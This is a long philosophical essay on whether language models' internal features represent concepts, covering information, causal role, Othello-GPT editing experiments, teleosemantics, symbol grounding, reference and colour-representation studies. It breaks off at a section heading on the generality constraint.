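People use more electricity on cold evenings, when they turn up the heating. A program that learns to predict the next hour's demand well from past demand alone therefore probably contains a number that varies with the temperature. Beckmann and Queloz raise the general point as an objection to their own view. Text also has hidden causes, such as which bridge the writer has in mind, and a model that compresses text efficiently must have internal variables that correlate with them. We should therefore expect any good model to have a state that correlates with talk of the Golden Gate Bridge, so finding one does not show that the state is about the bridge.

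Most replies to this objection keep the correlation and add further conditions. The conditions differ in what they rule out.

### What correlation leaves out

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures correlation as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise of learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise of learning X for someone who already knows Y. Let X be whether a passage mentions the bridge and Y whether the feature is active. If half the passages in a test mention the bridge, H(X) is 1 bit. If the feature is active on 90 per cent of the passages that mention the bridge and inactive on 90 per cent of those that don't, H(X | Y) is about 0.47 bits. The feature therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about X, the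 difference between the two.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because mutual information is symmetric and representation is not. If a feature inside Claude carries information about passages in a travel guide, the passages carry just as much information about the feature, but they don't represent it.

The measure also doesn't distinguish error from accuracy. A feature that was active on every passage except those about the bridge would still carry the full 1 bit. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how four disciplines use the word "representation", illustrates the problem with a person who puts on prism glasses and at first may reach left for an object on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information gives us no reason to call anything a misrepresentation.

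Information is also very common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. They would do so even if nobody ever counted them. A feature that responds to coffee will also carry some information about breakfast, Brazil and the word "espresso". If carrying information were enough for representation, the feature would represent all of these.

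### Use and causal role

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". In this example, a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be true or false, some state of the model must be able to represent a word as a verb even when it isn't one.

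Harding tests such claims by splitting the model at the layer of interest into an upstream part, which produces the activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. To find out whether the model uses information about verbs and nouns, a researcher removes that information from the vector, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the downstream part does worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the vector instead. If the explanation is right, BERT should accept the sentence once the vector marks "waltzes" as a noun.

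Yetman also starts from information but spells out use in more detail. The system must be able to adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that suits the state's content. This must enable behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. Somebody could use the map to soak up spilled milk, but this would have nothing to do with the streets it shows. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map concerns ink.

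The Golden Gate steering result is evidence that the feature has a causal role. If lowering the feature's activation made the model worse at answering everyday questions about the bridge, that would be better evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

Yetman leaves out Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, because accuracy does not guarantee success and some inaccuracy is harmless. A traveller who always reads an accurate map upside down will get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on them. But these cases don't show that a representation could be immune to error, and the second depends on the map being wrong about the smaller streets. Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient for representation and remains neutral on whether representations in language models amount to concepts. An account of concepts, however,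 does need to explain error, because people can misapply the concepts they have.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) proposed a definition of when a network represents a human concept, which Ronge and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. Part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the network's prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve familiar addition problems without it. The part must both respond to a concept and affect how the network uses that same concept, so a part that responded to coffee but whose removal only made the output ungrammatical would not represent coffee.

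### Othello-GPT

Researchers have tested most of these conditions on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model on millions of game transcripts, which listed moves such as "F5 D6 C3" but did not include the rules or describe the board. At its best, the model produced legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time.

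Li's team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why this did not settle whether the model represented the board. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves.

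The researchers therefore edited the activations. Imagine a row with a black disc, a white disc and a blank square, with black to move. Black may play on the blank square because that would trap the white disc. To simplify, suppose that one number in the vector is 1 when the middle square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. If researchers change that number from −1 to 1, the model should now treat the middle disc as black. There is then nothing to trap in this row, so the model should treat the move as illegal unless it would trap white discs along another line.

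The model's predictions changed as expected, and some of the moves it now favoured were illegal on the real board. The method worked even with arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce. After an edit, the model's internal state no longer matches the real game, and its mistakes are ones that fit the edited position. This is good evidence that the model uses the state, and that the state can misrepresent the board.

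Another experiment by Li's team tested whether the model had simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers retrained the model without the games that began with one particular move. On a test that included such games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. Yetman uses the result against the view that language models are huge look-up tables, since a table would have no entries for games left out of its training data.

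A defender of that view might say that the model retrieves answers approximately, by matching a new input to similar old ones. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that files words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has never seen "kitty", but the word shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so it answers *chaton*. Yetman replies that the files are representations of features of the input. That is fair, but calling them representations establishes little. They represent spelling, so a translator that knew only "kitten" and "cat" would also translate "kite" as *chaton*.

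Later studies complicated the picture of Othello-GPT. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found signs that the model uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general ones, to choose moves from the position. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that this may make its behaviour less like human reasoning. But rules applied to the position still require a state that represents it. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues found, using Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, that a model can do well on standard tests even when its internal representation of the game or city is only partly coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, in that they make some moves permissible and others not. Mastering them does not show that a model can represent physical processes.

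We should also be cautious about what the edited state represents. The position on the board follows logically from the list of moves, so we could say that the state represents either a disc or a fact about the moves so far. The choice hardly matters in Othello, because a game can be played entirely in notation. It matters more for bridges, which exist independently of anything written about them.

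### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the map match distances on the ground. Some philosophers think that a mind's internal states can similarly represent a set of things if the states can be paired with the things in a way that preserves the relations among them. Rats have brain cells that are active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some models of navigation, the rat's brain uses these relations among cells to find the shortest route to a goal.

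Goldstein and Levinstein describe similar matches in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed Llama 2 models for the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events, and the probes recovered arrangements that closely matched real geography and chronology.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between points in the activation space of a frog's neurons might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can also be a by-product of another match. Language models trained only on text tend to have similar activation vectors for the names of similar colours. But people also use those names in similar sentences, so the vectors may match the colours only because they match the statistics of colour words.

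Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations outside the system.

Mallory explains in *Formats of representation in large language models* how a transformer can meet the sensitivity requirement. Attention computes dot products between vectors, so the relation between two vectors can affect what the model does next. Older recurrent networks compress the preceding text into one vector and have no operation that compares the vectors for different words.

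Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found an example of this sensitivity. When asked about the capital of Poland, a model added a vector at certain layers that changed the model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. This often made the right capital more probable, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams considers this suggestive evidence that the model computes with the relation between a country and its capital.

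An experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick (2022) supports a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They gave a model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then changed all the codes but preserved the relations between colours, as if rotating the whole colour space. The model could hardly have memorised these new pairs, but it still scored 36 per cent, so it must have relied on some structure that relates the colour names to one another.

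The requirement about success is harder to test. Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. This made the model much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that these models had learned only to predict text, so the appropriate measure of success was whether their answers were probable, not whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the effect of distorting the geography with that of distorting the match to word statistics.

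Williams proposes adjusting a model's activation space to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to fit the pattern in which their names occur together. The two can differ, since Australia's capital is Canberra but its name may well occur more often with "Sydney". If the first adjustment improves the model's predictions more, the model is exploiting a correspondence with the real relation.

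The test would rule out a crude reliance on which words occur together, but not reliance on a subtler statistic. Most people who complete "The capital of Australia is" write "Canberra", so a model that tracked how writers complete such phrases would have nearly the same structure as one that tracked capitals. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test models on facts that most writers get wrong.

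Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that when two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, this leaves open what either model represents. Two students' notes can agree because both students heard the same lecture, whether or not the lecturer was right. Landau and Keren are objecting to Huh and colleagues (2024), who reported that larger and better models increasingly arrange inputs in similar ways, and proposed that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models have more opportunities to match by accident, and that much of the reported similarity disappears after correcting for this.

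### What makes an application wrong

Suppose a person sees a horse in bad light and takes it for a dog. If the person's mental state represented whatever causes it, it would represent both dogs and badly lit horses, and the person would not have made a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren argue that correlations alone cannot solve it.

The feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" raises the same problem. It may represent coffee and fire on "coffin" in error, or it may represent the letters "coff" and fire correctly on both words. Freiesleben's definition, as Ronge and colleagues quote it, does not clearly exclude the first reading, because it requires a part to respond to instances of the concept but does not explicitly require it to stay inactive otherwise.

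One way to distinguish representation from mere correlation is teleosemantics, the view that a state represents what it has the function of representing. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because it explains why animals with hearts survived, and a heart that fails to pump is defective even if it thumps. Similarly, a state whose function is to respond to dogs is in error when it responds to a horse.

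Mollo and Millière (2025), whose argument Beckmann and Queloz adopt, hold that training gives functions to a model's internal states. Suppose that early in training, a direction in the model responds slightly more to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge than to others, and slightly raises the probability of "Francisco". "Francisco" often comes next in those passages, so training strengthens the connections that raised its probability. After many such adjustments, the feature exists because of what its earlier versions did. If it later fires on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge, it is failing to do what training shaped it to do.

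Training differs from natural selection in that mutations are random, while training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Shea likewise counts both learning and natural selection among the processes that can stabilise a system's behaviour and so give rise to representation.

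This approach gives a plausible account of the coffin case. The steering test on the funeral sentence showed that the feature helps the model write "coffin", and training probably preserved the feature partly for that reason. If so, its firing on coffins is not an error, and it does not represent coffee. Researchers could check whether training preserved the feature for this reason by tracking it across copies of the model saved during training.

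A well-known objection to teleosemantics is that it makes too much depend on the past. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would talk and act like the original, but its states would have no history of selection, and so no functions. On a strict version of teleosemantics, it could not think about anything. The same difficulty would arise if a computer filled in a model's weights at random and happened to match Claude's. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts part of this conclusion, holding that a new duplicate would have no settled content but would acquire some as it learned from feedback. The objection may count against the theory, but it does not prevent a teleosemanticist from assigning functions to present models, all of which have been trained.

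Other philosophers think that correctness does not require a function. Beckmann and Queloz cite Ulf Hlobil (2015) for the view that it is enough if other people can assess how a thinker applies a concept. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since people grade their answers during training and correct them in use. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't depend on any claim about how a particular feature arose. It also provides a standard outside the model, so an answer isn't correct just because the model is disposed to give it.

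But people judge what a model writes and seldom see its features. Researchers who judge a feature's activations must first decide what the feature is for. Firing on "coffin" is a mistake if the label is "coffee", but not if it is "words that begin with coff". English speakers agree well enough about the word "coffee" to correct a model that misuses it, but that doesn't settle which label is right. A defender could reply that the standard for a feature comes from the words it helps to produce. This works best for features closely tied to one word. It helps less with the transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to both ferries and wormholes.

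### One feature scored

The more reliable coffee feature, in layer 18 of Llama 3.1, is a fairer test of the criteria than the one that fires on coffins. The evidence comes from Ronge and colleagues.

| Criterion | Evidence about the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding, Yetman) | It responds to text about coffee in three languages, and more strongly to closer matches | Met |
| Use (Harding) and causal role (Yetman) | Raising it adds coffee to the output; lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts | Met on a few prompts |
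| Robust behaviour (Yetman) | The steering tests covered only a few prompts | Open |
| Possible misrepresentation (Harding) | It misses "ristretto" and "crema", but the researchers did not test whether correcting it repairs an answer | Open |
| Co-activation and functional role (Freiesleben) | It responds to most coffee terms, and steering works in both directions | Largely met |
| Exploited structural correspondence (Williams) | This criterion concerns relations among several states | Not applicable to one feature alone |
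| Function from training (Mollo and Millière) | It helps the model write about coffee, but its history is unknown | Plausible |
| Assessment by others (Hlobil) | People can correct what the model writes about coffee | Met for the output, doubtful for the feature |

The feature does well on these criteria, but almost every favourable result would also hold if we replaced "coffee" with "text about coffee". The feature carries information about both, and steering it changes the text the model writes, whichever of the two it represents. The criteria give us good reason to say that the feature represents something, but they don't determine whether it represents coffee or text about coffee.

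### Is the function to indicate the bridge or to predict words?

Same-tracking alone does not show whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature tracks the bridge or only talk of it. On a teleosemantic account, that depends on what training selected the feature for.

Williams shows how the two functions differ by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. For a while few people hear the news, so most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that has not been retrained also answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's function is to state facts, but still right if its function is to predict text. Pre-training, the first stage of training, rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not discourage a false word when that word is the most probable continuation. Williams concludes that the function of a model with no further training is to predict the next token.

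In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a compatible view from the philosophy of scientific models. Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world. This thesis concerns whole models, however, and a part of a system can have a function that the whole lacks.

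Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training for prediction could select states that track physical facts, because a system that represents those facts can more easily predict the next word in a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, but that does not mean a frog's visual states represent only descendants. Williams agrees that a system's overall task does not determine what its parts represent. For example, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, a model might first represent the correct capital and then give a wrong answer.

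This reply shows that the feature could have the function of indicating the bridge, but not that it does. The feature helped to lower the prediction error only when the model was processing text about the bridge, so its history is consistent with indicating either the bridge or text about it. Teleosemanticists face the same ambiguity in animals. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Karen Neander, writing about toads, held that the state that triggers such a response represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond to them. Shea characterises the frog's task as catching flies or nutritious objects, because the nutrition explains why snapping survived.

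Neander's approach suggests that the feature represents text about the bridge, since text is what it responds to. Shea's approach seems to give more support to the view that it represents the bridge itself, but the parallel with flies is imperfect. Frogs would have gained nothing by catching flies that looked the same but were not nutritious. The bridge's colour, by contrast, affected pre-training only through what writers said about it. If the bridge had been grey and every writer had called it orange, pre-training would have shaped the feature in exactly the same way. Someone who thinks the feature represents the bridge can answer that a function depends on the actual history, in which writers called the bridge orange because it is.

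Later training gives a stronger reason to think that a model's internal states represent the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, often for honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the language model. Williams argues that the meaning and truth of the answers help cause those changes. The model can therefore acquire the function of giving true answers, and its internal states can acquire functions that serve this one.

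The raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so a convincing falsehood does as well as a fact. But when they know the facts or look them up, they prefer an answer partly because it is true. The argument is therefore stronger for a question about the capital of Poland than for an obscure one that the raters cannot check.

This argument also needs the later training to affect the feature. The bridge feature may well form during pre-training and change little afterwards. A teleosemanticist could still say that the later training preserved it because it contributed to true answers, much as natural selection can preserve an old trait for a new use. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, and now they also have the function of supporting flight. To show that this happened to the bridge feature, researchers would have to establish that removing it makes a fine-tuned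 model's answers less true, and that the feedback would have penalised that change.

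## Can a system trained on text have concepts of things it has never perceived?

Training may give a model's states the function of tracking real things, but it doesn't put a text-only model in direct contact with them. The model has processed the word "lavender" alongside words like "purple", "soap" and "Provence", but has never received input from a lavender plant. According to an old objection, the model therefore has nothing to connect any of its words to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot learn what its expressions mean.

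People have concepts of things they have only read about, such as Aristotle. But they have perceived other people, whereas a text-only model has perceived nothing, so any concepts it has would have to come through words alone.

The objection raises two questions: whether the word "lavender" refers to the plant when a model writes it, and whether any state inside the model is a concept of lavender. The answers can differ. When a machine prints "lavender" on a jar label, the word refers to the plant, although the machine has no concepts.

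### Butlin on models and chatbots

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that pure language models could not have our concepts but that some chatbots could. His example was a medical chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To understand "I have a rash", it would need a concept that refers to rashes.

Butlin assumed that a state represents skin only if it has a function that concerns skin. The functions of a system's parts depend on what the whole system is for, so we can estimate what a system represents by asking what information it needs. GPT-3's function was to continue text in a probable way. Butlin argued that this required information only about language, so GPT-3 could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

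GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test. Butlin thought this did not show knowledge of the world, because to say that Richard I was king before John, GPT-3 needed only to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. We would also expect a model that worked this way to repeat common misconceptions.

Someone could still use GPT-3 to answer trivia questions, which would in one sense give it a new function. Butlin therefore distinguished an artefact's proper function, which is what its makers built it to do, from an expedient function, which is a use that played no part in shaping it. He held that only proper functions determine what a system's states represent.

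The proper function of a medical chatbot would be to diagnose illness. It would probably keep a record of the user's condition, such as a red patch on the calf, and its advice would tend to be good only if that record was accurate. Although the chatbot would exchange only text with the user, its success would depend on the condition of the user's skin. Butlin concluded that it would probably represent skin and rashes, and could probably recombine these representations as the generality constraint requires.

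Butlin appealed to social externalism to show that the chatbot could also share the concepts people express with these words. Social externalism is the view that a language community's usage can fix what a speaker's concept refers to. Tyler Burge argued for it in 1979 by imagining a man who wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He then imagined the same man in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including one that affects the thigh. Nothing inside the man is different, but his belief could now be true. Only other people's usage has changed, so it must help determine what his concept refers to.

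Philosophers explain this influence in several ways, and Butlin argued that chatbots fit each explanation. On one account, speakers defer to experts, in that they are disposed to change how they use a word when experts correct them. A chatbot might call a pen mark on someone's skin a tattoo and stop doing so when the user objects, though current chatbots would usually retain the correction only for the rest of the conversation. On another account, speakers belong to a tradition in which everyone assumes that a word refers to the same thing each time. Fodor and Millikan hold that people often track things through what others say about them. A chatbot could track headaches this way, through a state that becomes active when users report having one.

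The chatbot would have an unusual conception of headaches, with excellent textbook knowledge but no experience of pain. Butlin replied that people can share a concept even if their conceptions are very different. For example, someone born without legs can understand a sentence about a footballer kicking a penalty.

### Feedback, tools and images

Butlin was writing before ChatGPT, when a pure language model and a chatbot with a practical purpose looked like two kinds of system. Developers now routinely turn language models into such chatbots by training them further on human feedback. Grindrod reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that Butlin has since modified his position.

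Mollo and Millière argue that feedback can give a model functions that concern the world, because raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of training should determine whether a model has meaningful states. Pre-training produces most of the impressive performance that leads people to ask whether those states have meaning. But feedback could still be what gives them meaning, just as a few strokes of a file can turn a blank piece of metal into the key to a particular door, although most of the work went into making the blank.

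Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a more serious difficulty for Butlin's account. Suppose a language model is already so good at dialogue that feedback training leaves every weight unchanged. On Butlin's account, the model could understand language after the training but not before, even though it is identical. If people then copied both versions, some copies would understand and others would not, depending on which version they came from. Søgaard considers this absurd.

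A teleosemanticist could accept this result, just as some accept that Davidson's swamp duplicate would at first have no thoughts. But the identical models would give the same answers to every question, so the supposed difference in their concepts could not explain anything they do. Søgaard also argues that pure language models already meet Butlin's tests for sharing concepts. Pre-training corrects a model whenever its use of a word differs from that of the writers it learns from, which resembles deference.

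Connecting a model to tools weakens the objection from missing contact in a different way. A model that can request a thermometer reading gets information about the temperature without a person first describing the weather. By Butlin's standard, it still matters whether developers trained or designed the system for this purpose, since otherwise it would have only an expedient function. The tool's purpose also matters. Training that rewards a model for writing programs that run may give it functions that concern programs, but none that concern lavender. By the same standard, a single chatbot might then have a concept of a computer file but not of lavender.

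Training a model on photographs of lavender creates a causal route from the plant to the model that does not pass through words. The original objection then applies only to properties that a photograph doesn't show, such as the plant's smell.

### Inheriting reference from a language

Even if a text-only model has no concept of lavender, its words may refer to lavender because they belong to a public language. Grindrod defends this view. He doubts that language models have meaningful mental states, but argues that they can meet the different conditions for meaningful speech set out in theories such as those of Gareth Evans and Millikan.

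Evans held that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly, can recognise it and can add new information to the practice, while consumers learn only the information already in it. Everybody alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can all use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers, and never producers.

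He cites tests of how well models classify names as evidence that they have stored the relevant information. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", a model should identify Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Models trained only on prediction gave promising results. On this view, a model's words do refer to things, but only because people have dealt with those things directly.

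Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because this intention settles which of several people with the same name they mean. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later parts of the conversation could settle who is meant instead.

Millikan's account of language does not require the speaker to have any particular mental state. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. A new instance of the word is meaningful if this benefit helps explain why the instance occurs. When an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "lavender", the word's usefulness does not help explain the trail. Grindrod argues that a word's usefulness does help explain why it appears in a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people use words.

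He thinks this is not true of a simple program that always chooses the word that most often follows the previous one. But that program's statistics also come from people who found the words useful, so the difference between it and a language model here seems to be one of degree.

Søgaard objects that this kind of link to human language is too easy to get. A model that learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to the people who wrote its training text. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from the connection. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model's words refer, since the words on a printed label refer even though the label understands nothing.

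### The argument that a model's outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) denies even that a model's words refer. It argues that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Intuitively, what Sita said is false, so her intention must have determined which meaning "bat" had, even though nobody recognised that intention. They extend this argument to unambiguous words. The same marks or sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker must settle which language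 they are using.

The intention need not be conscious. Sita has it if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she spoke. So on this theory, whether a model's word refers usually depends on whether the model has a suitable concept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think models have no concepts of things they have never perceived. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment, but this is true only of the token's initial vector, before attention adds information from the context. They also argue that a transformer cannot encode whether its vectors stand for words or for something else, such as amino acids. A similar argument would apply to nerve cells, which use the same kind of electrical signal for sights and sounds. A stronger reason is that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens,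 but it is disputed whether such training can produce states that represent the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that deference makes such intentions unnecessary, or nearly so. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has never met him and knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model acquires names in the same way.

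Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deferring requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name from others but does not use it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think deferring requires at most a minimal intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear reason why a model couldn't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an intention this general would not determine which kind of bat a speaker means. They add that the intentions they consider necessary are also minimal, and that models lack them.

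This answer is convincing only if their case against concepts in models succeeds. The aardvark example shows that an intention can take a name out of an existing practice, but not that staying in the practice also requires an intention.

If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that bats can. The user takes "bats" to mean the animals because this makes the answer relevant and informative, but on their view there is no fact about whether the chatbot meant the animals or baseball bats.

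Experiments on features could bear on this claim. If a state that responds to the animal but not to the equipment caused the model to write "bats", it might be the kind of state that explains Sita's choice of word. Philosophers would still have to decide whether that state is a concept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose texts look exactly like English texts but mean quite different things. Training on these texts would plausibly give a model the same weights as training on English. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning and so, unlike a photocopier, do not preserve it. An externalist can accept that the two models would be identical and still say that their words refer to different things, just as Putnam's twins are alike inside but only one refers to H2O by "water".

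### What text reveals about colour

Inherited reference could make a model's word "red" refer to red even if the model had learned very little about colours. Researchers have tested the separate question of how much a model can learn about colours from text. They often use CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates, for lightness, red versus green, and yellow versus blue. The distance between two colours in CIELAB roughly matches how different they look to people.

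Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether words for similar colours have similar vectors in three older language models. They used 18 common English colour words and located each in the colour space CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that 51 people had given that name. When BERT processed the words in sentences from the web, the rank correlation reached 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Shuffling the colours removed the significant correlations. FastText, a simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. Some of the structure of colour is therefore present in ordinary patterns of word use, and a simpler model than a transformer can capture it.

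Abdou and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict a sample's CIELAB coordinates from word vectors. BERT scored up to 0.76 on their measure, compared with 0.72 for simple counts of neighbouring words. This test was easier because they represented each sample by averaging the vectors for the names people had given it, so the input already contained information about how people name colours.

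Patel and Pavlick gave a larger model numerical codes for colours and had it name them. They suggest that text-only models may learn enough conceptual structure that a few examples can connect it to the world.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared newer models' similarities between colour descriptions with similarities in CIELAB, scoring the match at each layer from 0 to 1. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers of five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and the final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. In three of the models, the best layer was the initial one, which holds the vectors for the bare tokens, so the match was strongest before the model had processed any context.

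Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", scored only 0.07 to 0.10. The models' arrangements of colours agreed better between languages than with CIELAB, with between-language scores of 0.56 to 0.71 in the initial layer and 0.29 to 0.56 in the final one. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages group colours more than how colours look.

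A model can have considerable information about colour even when the overall match is weak. A linear probe on activations from the sixth layer of one model sorted descriptions into warm and cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The overall score compares whole vectors, which also carry information about the rest of the description, whereas a probe can select the directions that matter for colour.

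Training on images does not guarantee human-like colour concepts either. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) found that training GPT-4 on images as well as text did not necessarily improve its judgments of visual similarity. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested how 162 models trained on captioned pictures matched colours to 100 words. Many of their errors were well above the human baseline, and careful selection of the training data mattered more than its quantity. However, one comparison of sixteen networks, described in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), suggests that CLIP, which is also trained on captioned pictures, comes closest to people's fine-grained judgments of colour similarity.

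### A concept of red

Part of having a conception of red is knowing that red is more like orange than like green. The colour experiments are good evidence that models learn part of this conception from text. They do not show that any state in a model refers to red, because a spreadsheet of CIELAB colour coordinates also contains these similarities but has no concepts.

Søgaard gives structure a larger role. If a model's arrangement of colour words matches an independent representation of colours, such as one in a computer vision system, a simple mapping can connect the two. He calls this weak referential semantics because it links words to another representation of the world instead of to the world itself. He suggests that this structure naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while proper names depend more on chains of communication.

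The same structure can fit the colours in more than one way. If four colours are evenly spaced around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, exchanging red and green leaves every distance the same, because yellow and blue are each 90 degrees from both. A system that knew only the distances could not tell which point was red. The real space of colours is less symmetrical, so the best match may be unique. But Patel and Pavlick's model did about as well with rotated colour codes as with the true ones, so the examples in the prompt, not the structure alone, determined which colour went with "red".

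Social externalism offers another way to fix the reference. If a model has a state that it uses with the word "red" and adjusts to match the community's usage, that state could refer to red even if the model has poor information about colours. The colour experiments would then show how much the model knows about red, and the argument that it has the concept would rest on how the state works and how it is connected to the language.

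Some philosophers would still deny that the model has one particular concept of red, because they believe in phenomenal concepts, which a thinker can have only after having the relevant conscious experience. The usual example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has learned all about colour in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball replied in 2009 that if social externalism is true, Mary can acquire the ordinary concept of red from her books. A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that "red" expresses two concepts and that Mary lacks one of them. Butlin argues that even then, the concept she has would be enough to understand "rashes are typically red". A chatbot could have that concept too, although Mary has seen black and white and the chatbot has seen nothing.

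## Can models recombine their concepts and reason with them?

Even if a state inside a model refers to red, it may not be a concept of red. On many theories, having a concept also requires being able to combine it with others to form new thoughts, and to reason with it. A state that became active at every mention of red but did nothing else would not meet these requirements.

### The generality constraint

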